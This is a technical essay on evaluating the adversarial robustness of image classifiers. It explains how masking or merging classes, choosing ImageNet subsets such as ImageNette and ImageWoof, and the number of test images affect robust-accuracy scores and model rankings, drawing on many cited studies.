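Testing only some classes can change the robustness score a lot even if the label set stays the same, because some classes are much easier to attack than others. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD. It was 52.1% overall, 71.6% on automobiles and 25.3% on cats. The four vehicle classes average 66.3%, so testing only vehicles would raise the score by 14 points,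 even though the network still chooses from all ten labels.

The usual precaution is to compare accuracies measured on the same label set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested ImageNet models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shares 113 classes with ImageNet. They compared the results with the models' accuracy on the same 113 ImageNet classes, instead of the published accuracy on all 1,000.

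### Why masking and merging can't lower robust accuracy

If the network and the images stay the same, removing wrong answers can only help the classifier. The proof is short. Let S be the chosen classes, and take an image x whose true class y is in S. With the full label set, the image counts as robust if

f_y(x + δ) > fᵢ(x + δ) for every permitted δ and every wrong class i.

With logit masking, the same inequality has to hold only for the wrong classes in S. Any image that passes the full test therefore passes the masked test too, and averaging over the images gives

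RA_masked(ε) ≥ RA_full(ε).

Suppose the tester merges classes into groups and counts a prediction as correct if the class with the largest logit is in the same group as y. Since y is in its own group, an image whose prediction stays y under every permitted change also passes the merged test, so RA_merged(ε) ≥ RA_full(ε). Setting ε to zero gives the same inequality for clean accuracy.

A network might give a photograph of a Norwich terrier a logit of 9.0 for that breed, 8.2 for the very similar Norfolk terrier and 3.1 for tabby cat, the highest-scoring class that isn't a dog. If the permitted changes can narrow the gap between the top logit and any other by at most 2, an attacker can make the network choose Norfolk terrier but not tabby cat, so the image fails the full test. It passes if the tester merges all dog breeds into one class, or masks all but ten classes and keeps no other dog among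 them. If the Norfolk terrier is one of the ten, the image still fails.

The gain from masking depends on how many wrong classes the attacker can reach, and which ones. If the attacker can reach 20 of the 999 wrong classes and the tester draws nine wrong classes at random, there is about an 83% chance that none of those 20 is among the nine. If the attacker can reach all 999, as may happen with an undefended network at a large ε, masking doesn't help.

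The proof applies to true robust accuracy, and measured scores can violate the inequality. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which covers every wrong class in a ten-class test but only a few in the full test, so measured robust accuracy can be lower with masking. Testing the full classifier on the adversarial examples from the masked test fixes this, since each of them must fool it too. Attack success rates can also mislead. If masking raises clean accuracy from 60% to 90% and robust accuracy from 30% to 40%, the success rate over correctly classified images rises from 50% to 56%, although the classifier has become more robust.

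Testers also need to run a new attack after they change the label set. In another test, Tian and colleagues used a variant of PGD to attack a robust network on 1,000 cat pictures. The network labelled 262 of the attacked pictures as cats, 641 as other animals and 97 as vehicles. Merging the ten classes into animals and vehicles without running a new attack would raise the accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 90.3%. But the attack was designed only to change the label from "cat", and one aimed at the vehicle classes might have produced more vehicle labels.

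*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) targeted each class in turn, using 20-step PGD at 8/255 on a robust CIFAR-10 network. In some cases, attacks that tried to make the network label vehicles as animals had success rates of almost zero. For networks like this one, a high score on the merged task of telling animals from vehicles probably reflects real robustness, at least for the vehicle pictures.

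The proof doesn't cover merging by adding up the probabilities within each group, which some testers do instead of grouping the predicted class. Adding them up can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, if a network shown a tabby gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.4 and three dog breeds 0.2 each, its top label is correct, but after merging, "dog" has 0.6 and "cat" has 0.4.

### Why the proof fails after retraining

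The proof compares the same logits over a longer and a shorter list of classes. Retraining the network, or only its final layer, changes how the logits depend on the image, so inequalities that held for the old logits may not hold for the new ones.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Training could produce the old network with its extra logits removed, so the best possible ten-class network of that design is at least as robust as this masked network. The same is true of the old network with the best possible new final layer. But training doesn't reliably find the most robust weights, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness.

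A network trained from scratch on ten ImageNet classes has about 13,000 training images instead of 1.28 million. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) varied the amount of training data on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and concluded that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance. The robustness lost by training on less data could outweigh the robustness gained by having fewer classes.

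Tian and colleagues attacked a network so that it classified 200 CIFAR-10 cat images as dogs. When they removed all dogs from the training set and retrained, 119 of these images became robust. The other 81 did not, although "dog" was no longer a possible answer. The count leaves out any cat images that were robust before retraining but not after, so the net gain may be smaller. In a separate experiment, they kept all ten classes and weakened only the part of the training loss that makes dogs robust. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs, so training can shift the border between two classes in favour of either one.

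### Experiments on the number of classes

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks in the ordinary way on growing sets of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They started with the lowest-numbered classes and added the others in order. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and two other methods, and counted only images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes grew on all three datasets, with some random fluctuations.

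Each added class also brought more training images, which may explain part of the fall. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues also tried adding training images while keeping the classes fixed. Accuracy under attack fell at first and recovered only when the training set was large.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, controlled for training set size on MNIST. They trained nine networks, with two to ten digits as classes, once on all available images and once on 10,000 images divided equally among the classes. In both versions, robustness fell as the number of classes rose, so the size of the training set can't be the whole explanation. But with the total fixed, each class had 5,000 images when there were two classes and only 1,000 when there were ten. The researchers also added the digits in order, starting with 0 and 1, which look very different,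 so the networks with more classes also had to separate digits that look more alike. They attacked the networks with single-step FGSM because a strong attack might have hidden the differences.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) reports a cleaner test, in which every network trained on the same CIFAR-10 images and only the labels differed. One network learned the usual ten classes. The others learned some classes separately and the rest as a single class, "other", down to a network with two labels, such as "cat" and "other". At test time, every network had to decide whether the picture showed the chosen class, and an attack counted as successful only if it changed that answer. The researchers used adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and repeated the experiment for 20 random orders of the classes.

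Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference to robust accuracy, but reducing it to four or two clearly raised it. The attacker had the same goal against every network, so this gain came from training with fewer labels and is separate from the gain from masking. Under ordinary training, however, accuracy on clean images was slightly higher with more labels.

Qian and colleagues then combined ten yes-or-no networks into one ten-class classifier. With ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 61.5% to 63.5% in the ℓ2 norm and from 43.2% to 44.4% in the ℓ∞ norm. These gains are small, and some of the difference may come from a less effective attack, because a combination of networks is harder to attack well than a single network.

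Wang suggests a reason why many classes could harm a network with an ordinary final layer. When there are many classes and many features, an image's feature vector is nearly at right angles to the weight vectors of almost all classes. Logits are most sensitive to small rotations of the feature vector near a right angle, and the many unrelated classes can add to the disturbance.

### A case where fewer labels hurt

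In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result from Qian and colleagues. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either ten labels or two. The two labels were odd and even digits for MNIST, and the first five and last five classes for CIFAR-10. They tested both kinds of network on the two-label task with PGD in the ℓ2 norm, and the networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy as ε grew.

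Their theory explains how this can happen. Suppose that the inputs form k clusters, that the centres of the clusters all have length √d and are at right angles to each other, and that half of the clusters carry each label. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained on the two labels learns, in effect, the sum of the centres on each side. The attacker can then subtract a little of every centre on the right side and add a little of every centre on the wrong side. Each of these k small changes helps, and a total change of length about

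√(d/k)

is enough to alter the label. A network trained on all k cluster labels learns each centre separately. The attacker now has to move the input about halfway to a centre with the other label, a distance of √(d/2). With ten clusters that is 2.2 times as far.

The two studies differ in several ways, so they don't directly contradict each other. Qian and colleagues used adversarial training and separated one class from the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues used ordinary training, split the classes into two equal groups, and merged the ten-label network's output by adding logits, which the proof for merging doesn't cover. I suspect the training method matters most, because nothing in ordinary training discourages a fragile sum of features, but no experiment here varies only the training method. Until one does, we can't assume that retraining with fewer labels makes a classifier more robust.

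*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) goes further and calls two-class models "inherently more robust". Its evidence comes from adversarial changes made using other networks with more classes, but a white-box attacker might find changes that this method misses.

### A limit that tightens with the number of classes

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed. They make three assumptions:

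- A generator produces each image from a list of independent, normally distributed numbers.
- The generator is smooth. If the list moves by a distance s, the image moves by at most ω(s), where ω is an increasing function.
- The classifier gives each of its K labels to an equal share of the images.

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and choose a so that Φ(a) = 1 − 1/K. Then the share of images whose label changes within a distance of ω(s) is at least

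1 − K × (1 − Φ(a + s)).

For K ≥ 5, this is never less than

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−s²/2) × exp(−s × √(ln(K² / (4π ln K)))),

which shows the role of K more directly. (The paper prints the image distance in place of s in the last factor, but its proof gives s.) The first formula gives these values at s = 1:

| Number of classes K | Share of images that some change within ω(1) relabels |
|---|---|
| 2 | at least 68% |
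| 10 | at least 89% |
| 100 | at least 96% |
| 1,000 | at least 98% |

This happens because each class occupies a smaller share of the space when there are more classes, and a small region has few points far from its border.

The effect is weaker than it may appear from the table. Fawzi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the average distance to a different label. If ω is linear, that bound is proportional to ln(4π ln K) / √(2 ln K), which falls from 1.57 for ten classes to 1.20 for 1,000, a drop of less than a quarter.

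The theorem gives an upper limit on robustness, and real networks are far below it. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that changes of up to 10% of an image's typical length can relabel a quarter of the images. For an adversarially trained network, changes of about 0.2% were enough. Reducing the number of classes raises the limit, but the network's own robustness could still rise or fall. Because the theorem compares different ways of dividing the *same* images into classes, it applies better to merging classes than to choosing ten ImageNet classes, which also changes the images. In an earlier bound that the paper cites, the probability of fooling the classifier is instead lower when there are more classes.

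### Similar classes matter as well as their number

Classifiers trained on datasets with the same number of classes can differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. Li, Fan and colleagues built three datasets of 11 classes each, with 1,000 training images per class, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. The classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures in the first dataset, ordinary ImageNet categories in the second, and random noise at 11 levels of brightness in the third. The network trained on editing styles was the least robust, and the one trained on brightness levels was the most robust. Robustness increased with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them.

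Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of which wrong classes adversarial examples are assigned to, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They took 19,025 ImageNet images that seven networks all labelled correctly, altered the images to fool one network and recorded the labels that the other networks gave. They obtained 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one they were made on. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the fooled network's top five classes for the unaltered image.

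Many of these labels were also close in meaning. The table compares the share of wrong labels that stayed within a group of animals with the share expected if wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

| Group | ImageNet classes in the group | Wrong labels within the group | Expected if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
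| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

A ten-class subset with only one dog breed removes the wrong labels that accounted for most of the errors on dogs. But these percentages can't be used to correct for the missing classes. The examples come from transfer attacks, so the wrong label is whichever one the second network happened to give. A white-box attacker who could no longer use other breeds would target another class. The PGD attacks also used an ℓ∞ limit of 38/255, more than nine times RobustBench's 4/255 for ImageNet. And Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that even an old network such as AlexNet labels correctly, which probably excludes many of the images that are hardest to tell apart.

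### Should confusing two dog breeds count as a failure?

Ozbulak and colleagues doubt that mistaking one brown dog breed for another deserves the same weight as misreading a road sign, and describe many of these errors as plausible misclassifications. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly reserves the term "hierarchical adversarial example" for cases where the wrong label belongs to a different broad class, and argues that such mistakes have much more severe consequences.

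The argument for counting breed errors is that the network identified the breed correctly before the attacker changed the picture. All seven networks in the ImageNet study could identify these dogs. An attacker who can change the predicted breed at will controls the output, even if the result looks harmless.

This argument is weaker at large perturbation sizes, where a person might no longer give the picture its original label. Most people can't identify a Norwich terrier even in an unaltered picture, and a change of 38/255 may blur the details an expert would use. At 4/255 those details should mostly survive, so predicting the wrong breed is more clearly an error by the network.

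I think the choice of classes should depend on what the classifier is used for. An app that identifies breeds fails if it gets the breed wrong. Qian and colleagues give the example of airport security, where the system may only need to decide whether an item is dangerous, so confusing two harmless items doesn't matter. The tester should choose the label set on this basis before running any attack, since choosing it afterwards makes it easy to pick the grouping with the best score. If both the single classes and the groups matter, the tester can report robust accuracy for each, using a separate attack for each.

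Reporting only the share of mistakes that stay within the right group is less useful. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) uses this measure on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. Suppose one model makes 40 mistakes on 100 images, 30 of them within the right group, and another makes 20, 10 of them within the right group. The first model scores better, at 75% against 50%, even though both models choose the wrong group on ten images and the first makes twice as many mistakes overall.

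## ImageNet subsets in use and whether their results carry over

Most researchers use a ready-made subset of ImageNet, mainly because adversarial training on all 1.28 million training images takes a lot of compute. Using a well-known subset can also make results comparable across papers, but only if the papers use the same classes, images and attack. Results on a subset may not carry over to the full dataset.

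### What the named subsets contain

| Subset | Classes | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as church, parachute and golf ball | quick experiments |
| ImageWoof | ten kinds of dog | a harder counterpart to ImageNette |
| Restricted ImageNet | animals, in nine groups drawn from 203 ImageNet classes | cheaper adversarial training |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 classes, with no official list | a compromise between ten classes and 1,000 |
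| Tiny ImageNet | 200 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | a student competition at Stanford |

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, made ImageNette and ImageWoof. ImageNette has two versions. The second pools the training and test images of the ten classes and splits them again, so its test set contains images that a network pretrained on the whole of ImageNet has already learned from. This matters because many researchers start from such a network. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) use the first version to avoid this overlap.

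*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested two networks with ImageNet weights on 3,925 ImageNette images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, or 500 for ten classes, so at least 3,425 of these images must come from ImageNet's training set, which the networks were trained on. The networks labelled 99.8% and 99.9% of the images correctly, compared with about 80% on ImageNet. ImageNette's easy classes explain some of that gap, and testing on training images may explain some of the rest. Networks tend to classify training images with more confidence, so accuracy under attack may be too high as well.

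Tsipras and colleagues made Restricted ImageNet because adversarial training on the full dataset was too difficult and took too much computation for their purposes. Their text describes eight groups of classes, but their table lists nine: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset has to decide which count to trust. The effect on the score depends on which group is in doubt, because the groups differ greatly in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the subset, and frogs make up only three.

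If a test on Restricted ImageNet uses all the ImageNet validation images of its classes, 5,900 of the 10,150 images show dogs. A classifier that labels every image "dog" then has a robust accuracy of 58% at every perturbation size. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy on dogs and 50% on each of the other groups scores 73% over all images, but only 54% if every group counts equally. Papers that use Restricted ImageNet should therefore report how they average accuracy.

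Tsipras and colleagues also used smaller perturbations in that paper than is usual for ImageNet. Their limits were 0.005 (about 1.3/255) in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2. RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255, about three times as large.

The name "ImageNet-100" fixes the number of classes but not which ones, so two papers can use it for different data. How much this matters depends on how the classes were chosen. If robust accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the average over 100 randomly drawn classes has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the average over ten has one of about 6. The average over classes chosen by theme can be much further from the ImageNet average than these random draws would typically be.

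Tiny ImageNet is a fixed subset with 100,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The images are small, and their low resolution also makes results differ from those on ImageNet.

### Six subsets of ten classes

The clearest evidence that the choice of classes matters comes from ImageNet subsets with ten classes each. In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) studied dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. For comparison, they also trained networks on the full data of six such subsets. They used the same plain five-block convolutional architecture each time, shrank all images to 128 × 128 pixels, and trained without adversarial examples.

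The table gives their results under AutoAttack at 1/255, the smallest perturbation they tested. The survival column shows accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. The last column shows the highest accuracy under the same attack among networks trained on distilled data of one to 50 synthetic images per class.

| Subset | Theme | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Survival | Best with distilled data |
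|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | mixed | 86.4% | 53.4% | 62% | 40.4% |
| ImageSquawk | birds | 86.4% | 48.0% | 56% | 27.8% |
| ImageYellow | yellow things | 84.4% | 48.0% | 57% | 38.2% |
| ImageFruit | fruit | 67.4% | 23.8% | 35% | 20.0% |
| ImageMeow | cats, tame and wild | 69.0% | 14.0% | 20% | 16.0% |
| ImageWoof | dogs | 67.2% | 12.4% | 18% | 13.6% |

Under the same attack, the network trained on ImageNette keeps more than four times as much accuracy as the one trained on ImageWoof, although both use the same architecture and image size and choose among ten labels. All these scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images per subset and a sampling error of up to about four points either way. The 41-point gap between ImageNette and ImageWoof is far larger than this error, but the order of the top three subsets is uncertain.

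Differences in clean accuracy explain only part of the gap. The networks for ImageFruit and ImageWoof have almost the same clean accuracy, but the ImageFruit network keeps nearly twice as much of it under attack. Similarity between the classes is a likely cause. As the previous section described, attacks on ImageNet networks mostly change the prediction from one kind of dog to another, and in ImageWoof every wrong answer is a dog. ImageSquawk is also limited to one group of animals, birds, but its score is close to ImageYellow's. The birds include flamingos, peacocks and king penguins, which look very different from one another.

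The gap between ImageNette and ImageWoof is easy to miss at larger perturbation sizes. At 2/255, the scores are 17.6% on ImageNette and 0.4% on ImageWoof. At 4/255, the benchmark size for ImageNet, they are 0.4% and 0%, so the two networks would look equally defenceless. By contrast, an adversarially trained transformer from Mo and colleagues has 74.6% robust accuracy on ImageNette at 8/255. Robust accuracy on ImageNette varies so much with training and perturbation size that a score is hard to interpret unless the paper states both.

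Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, tested a distillation method designed for robustness on the same six subsets. With ten synthetic images per class, accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was 26.1% on ImageNette, 20.2% on ImageYellow, 15.2% on ImageSquawk, 13.8% on ImageFruit, 10.0% on ImageMeow and 7.4% on ImageWoof. Some subsets seem to be inherently harder, because the order is nearly the same as in the table above even though the training data, training method, attack and perturbation size all differ.

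It's unclear how large the gap would be between networks with full adversarial training. The gap probably wouldn't vanish, because Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 46 points more accurate under attack on automobiles than on cats.

Even between larger datasets, the number of classes is a poor guide to which will give higher accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary networks with AutoAttack at 1/255 and found 7.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 9.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet had the higher score even though it has twice as many classes and its network had much lower clean accuracy, 38.8% against 55.7%. Its pictures are also larger and its network has one more block, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

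Wu and colleagues asked whether training on distilled data makes a network more or less robust than training on the original data, and the answer also depends on the subset. At 1/255, networks trained on the original data are ahead by 20 points on ImageSquawk (birds) and by 13 on ImageNette. On ImageMeow (cats) and ImageWoof, networks trained on distilled data are ahead by one or two points, which is within the sampling error.

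### The same architectures with 100 and with 1,000 classes

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) trained networks on ImageNet-100. For the same architectures on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they either trained networks or used published weights. The paper tests a hypothesis about how similar robust networks are to one another, but its appendix gives every network's accuracy under attack. The next table shows the four architectures listed for both datasets. All perturbation sizes are in the ℓ2 norm, and a dash marks a network that the paper doesn't include.

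| Architecture | Ordinary training, tested at 0.25: 1,000 classes | 100 classes | Adversarial training at 0.25: 1,000 classes | 100 classes | Adversarial training at 0.5: 1,000 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.0% | 45.9% | 67.4% | 73.6% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 29.4% | 51.4% | 69.8% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.8% | 57.5% | – | 78.3% | – | 75.2% |
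| VGG-16 | 10.9% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 74.6% | 59.3% | 69.5% |

Every score is higher with 100 classes, which is consistent with the previous section's arguments, although these networks also trained on different amounts of data. The increase varies too much to be used to convert scores between the two class counts. It is 20 to 31 points for the ordinary networks and 4 to 13 points for the adversarially trained ones. Even with the same adversarial training, Wide ResNet-50-2 gains 5 points at 0.25 while VGG-16 gains 13.

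These unequal gains change which model ranks higher. With 1,000 classes, adversarially trained ResNet-50 leads VGG-16 by about 6 points at a perturbation size of 0.25 and 5 points at 0.5. With 100 classes, VGG-16 leads by one point at both perturbation sizes. The ImageNet-100 scores are consistent with a test set of 5,000 images, so VGG-16's one-point lead could be chance, but the disappearance of ResNet-50's lead is too large a change to be chance.

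The change comes almost entirely from clean accuracy. At 0.25, both networks keep between 90% and 93% of their clean accuracy under attack, on either dataset. But VGG-16's clean accuracy is 5.6 points below ResNet-50's with 1,000 classes and 0.7 points above it with 100. A tester who moves to a subset should therefore first check whether the models' ranking by clean accuracy has changed, since at small perturbation sizes their ranking by robust accuracy will often change with it.

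The paper also reports scores at ℓ2 sizes of 1 and 3, but the ones for 1,000 classes look wrong. With 1,000 classes, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 62.8% to 59.5% under attack at size 3, a loss of only 3.4 points. At the same size, the same architecture loses 22 points on ImageNet-100, and the larger Wide ResNet-50-4 loses 24 points in the 1,000-class table. If the figures were right, ResNet-50 would be 12 points more robust with 1,000 classes than with 100. The most likely explanation is that the researchers attacked most of the 1,000-class networks at a smaller size than the table suggests.

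Klabunde and colleagues tested whether networks represent images more similarly as they become more robust, whatever their architecture. On the full ImageNet, all four of their similarity measures rose with robustness. On ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only one of the four showed a statistically significant increase. They compared seven architectures on ImageNet but only four on ImageNet-100, so the smaller test was less likely to detect a trend. Still, a researcher who had used only ImageNet-100 would have doubted a finding that was clear on the full dataset.

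### Whether rankings survive a change of dataset

Scores that don't carry over from a subset may still be useful if the ranking of models does. Two models keep their order if their scores change by similar amounts, just as they do when a weak attack overestimates the robustness of both by similar amounts.

Mo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that rankings can fail to carry over. They adversarially trained convolutional networks and transformers and tested them with AutoAttack under ℓ∞. Their main comparison pairs ResNet-50 with Swin-Ti and WideResNet-50-2 with Swin-S, so that the networks in each pair have roughly similar numbers of parameters. Swin is a transformer that merges small image patches into larger ones step by step. The table adds two larger transformers from the same paper.

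| Network | Type | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNet-1k, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 49.02% | 61.00% | – |
| Swin-Ti | transformer | 43.98% | 71.80% | – |
| WideResNet-50-2 | convolutional | 51.33% | 62.00% | 38.14% |
| Swin-S | transformer | 44.88% | 73.80% | – |
| Swin-B | transformer | 46.89% | 74.60% | 37.91% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 49.06% | 67.00% | 28.81% |

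In the two matched pairs, the convolutional network leads by 5 and 6 points on CIFAR-10, and the transformer leads by 11 and 12 points on ImageNette. The ImageNette figures come from only 500 images, but the reversal is much too large to be explained by sampling error. On ImageNet-1k, Swin-B and WideResNet-50-2 are nearly level. Mo and colleagues compare 38.61% for Swin-B with 38.14% for WideResNet-50-2 and conclude that transformers have great potential. The Swin-B figure includes two training additions that the paper proposes, and without them Swin-B is slightly behind.

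So whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks has a different answer on each of the three datasets. Raw scores can also differ widely between datasets. In the Swin-B row, the score on ImageNette is almost twice the score on ImageNet-1k, even though the ImageNette attacker may change each pixel value by twice as much.

The rows differ in training as well as architecture. Mo and colleagues tuned the training recipe for the transformers but used default settings for the convolutional networks. On ImageNet-1k, the WideResNet-50-2 score is a RobustBench entry, while the transformers had only ten epochs of adversarial training. All the networks for the two small datasets started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they had already learned ImageNette's ten classes but had never seen CIFAR-10's images. This pretraining may help whichever architecture was already better on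 ImageNet.

Comparing only the transformers is fairer because they shared a recipe. The paper lists ten, from four families with two or three sizes each. Under its final recipe, which includes the two additions, the rank correlation between AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette is only 0.13. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the three Swin networks, which take the top three places on ImageNette but are fifth, seventh and last on CIFAR-10. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.85.

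Mo and colleagues suggest that Swin's design suits large images with objects at several scales, which CIFAR-10, with its 32-pixel images, lacks. If so, the ranking doesn't carry over when a model has a feature that helps on only one of the datasets. Rankings within a family carried over much better. In all eight pairs of networks from the same family, the larger one was more robust on both datasets.

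The ranking of two networks on ImageNette matches their ranking on ImageNet-1k in one comparison and reverses in another. Swin-B leads ViT-B by 7.6 points on ImageNette and by 9.1 on ImageNet-1k, but trails it on CIFAR-10. ViT-B leads WideResNet-50-2 by 5 points on ImageNette but trails it by 9 on ImageNet-1k. The two networks were trained differently only in the second comparison, so the reversal is weaker evidence against ImageNette than it appears.

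Räber and colleagues report a pattern that did carry over. They compared three defences on the same two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Each defence compresses the image and restores it before classification, to try to erase the attacker's changes. One uses JPEG compression, and the other two use ELIC and HiFiC, which are neural networks trained to compress images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNette under ten steps of iterated FGSM at 8/255. The attacker ignores the compression in the "unaware" columns and computes gradients through it in the "aware" columns.

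| Defence | ResNet-50, unaware | ResNet-50, aware | ViT-B/16, unaware | ViT-B/16, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

The learned methods are far better than JPEG at protecting the transformer from an attacker unaware of the defence, but every defence loses most of its benefit against an attacker who knows about it. Räber and colleagues repeated the tests on 1,000 random ImageNet images and found generally the same trends at lower accuracy. On these images, compression also reduced clean accuracy more, especially for ResNet-50, and accuracy fell more noticeably as the perturbation size grew.

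Räber and colleagues also tried compressing and restoring an image several times in a row. More rounds helped on both datasets, but the number that seemed sufficient on ImageNette was too small for ImageNet. On ImageNette, five rounds of JPEG brought ResNet-50's accuracy under an aware attack at 8/255 to more than 90%. On ImageNet, ten rounds didn't bring accuracy close to its level without an attack at any quality setting, and the researchers had to go up to 50 rounds to see it level off. These high scores may overstate robustness, because a long chain of compression steps can mask the gradient, as with the compression defences described earlier.

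The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The first difference is that Mo and colleagues used AutoAttack, while the ImageNet comparison by Räber and colleagues used FGSM, ten-step iterative FGSM and ten-step PGD. A weak attack can produce the same pattern on two datasets merely because it fails in the same way on both. The agreement between datasets therefore shows that the defences rank similarly against these particular attacks, but it is weaker evidence about their robust accuracy.

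The comparison of defences was also more likely to carry over than the comparison of architectures. Räber and colleagues kept the classifiers' weights, and ImageNette's classes are part of ImageNet, so only the images and the label set changed. Mo and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset, so the training could also change how well each architecture did. Some of the differences between defences were also large. JPEG trailed the learned methods by about 40 points on the transformer, and a gap of that size can remain even when the individual scores change a lot. Huang and colleagues found a stable order by drift with 100 and 1,000 classes, which fits the same explanation as Räber and colleagues' result, because their encoders' weights also stayed fixed.

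The comparison by Li, Ma and colleagues may be weaker evidence for stable rankings than it appears. Their distillation method beats an older one, MTT, in all 90 comparisons, which cover six ten-class subsets, five attacks and three amounts of synthetic data. But the MTT scores are identical to those Wu and colleagues had already published, so they were probably taken from that paper, and the two methods may not have faced exactly the same attack code. The new scores also suggest a possible problem with the attacks. With one synthetic image per class, accuracy on ImageWoof is 8.3% under PGD and 7.4% under the single-step FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. A difference in attack strength would favour the same method on every subset and could make its lead look more general than it is.

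Whether a ranking on a custom dataset carries over to ImageNet depends more on the size of the lead and the kind of models compared than on whether the dataset is a standard subset. Two sizes of one architecture with the same training will probably keep their order, but two different architectures may not, even if the lead seems large. In the ImageNet-100 comparison, the gains of two adversarially trained networks differed by 8 points, and between CIFAR-10 and ImageNette the gains within the two matched pairs differed by 16 and 18 points. These figures come from a handful of networks, so they aren't firm thresholds. But a three-point gap between a transformer and a convolutional network on ten ImageNet classes is very little evidence about which would lead on all 1,000.

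## How many images are attacked and how they are chosen

A three-point gap between two models can also come from chance in which images were picked. A tester who attacks 1,000 images wants to know how the model does on similar images in general, and a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different score.

### Sampling error

Suppose many testers each draw n images at random and attack the same model in the same way. If its robust accuracy on all such images is p, about 95% of their scores will lie within

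1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p. This margin is largest when p is 50%.

| Images attacked | 95% margin at 50% robust accuracy | 95% margin at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 512 | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images and about four times as much computing time. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics card to run AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10 with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so people testing slower models often use far fewer images.

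The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If no image survives, it gives a margin of zero, even for a test of ten images. A model with robust accuracy p fails on all n images with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The true robust accuracy could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.3% if none of 1,000 images survives, and as high as 26% if none of ten does.

The margin of error describes how much the score might change on new images. RobustBench attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so its scores have no sampling error for those images. But a model that leads by 0.2 points on them might not lead on 10,000 new photographs of the same ten classes.

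RobustBench attacks 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because some attacks take too much compute to run on all of them. Croce and colleagues drew the 5,000 at random once and published the image identifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses the same 5,000 images. The original AutoAttack study by Croce and Hein used only 1,000 ImageNet images, so the margin of error on its ImageNet scores is more than twice RobustBench's.

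RobustBench's 5,000 images include about five per class, so a tester who keeps only ten classes has about 50 images and a margin of error of about 14 points. Using every validation image from those classes gives 500 images and a margin of 4.4 points. Reducing the margin further requires new photographs, because a pretrained network has usually learned from the training images.

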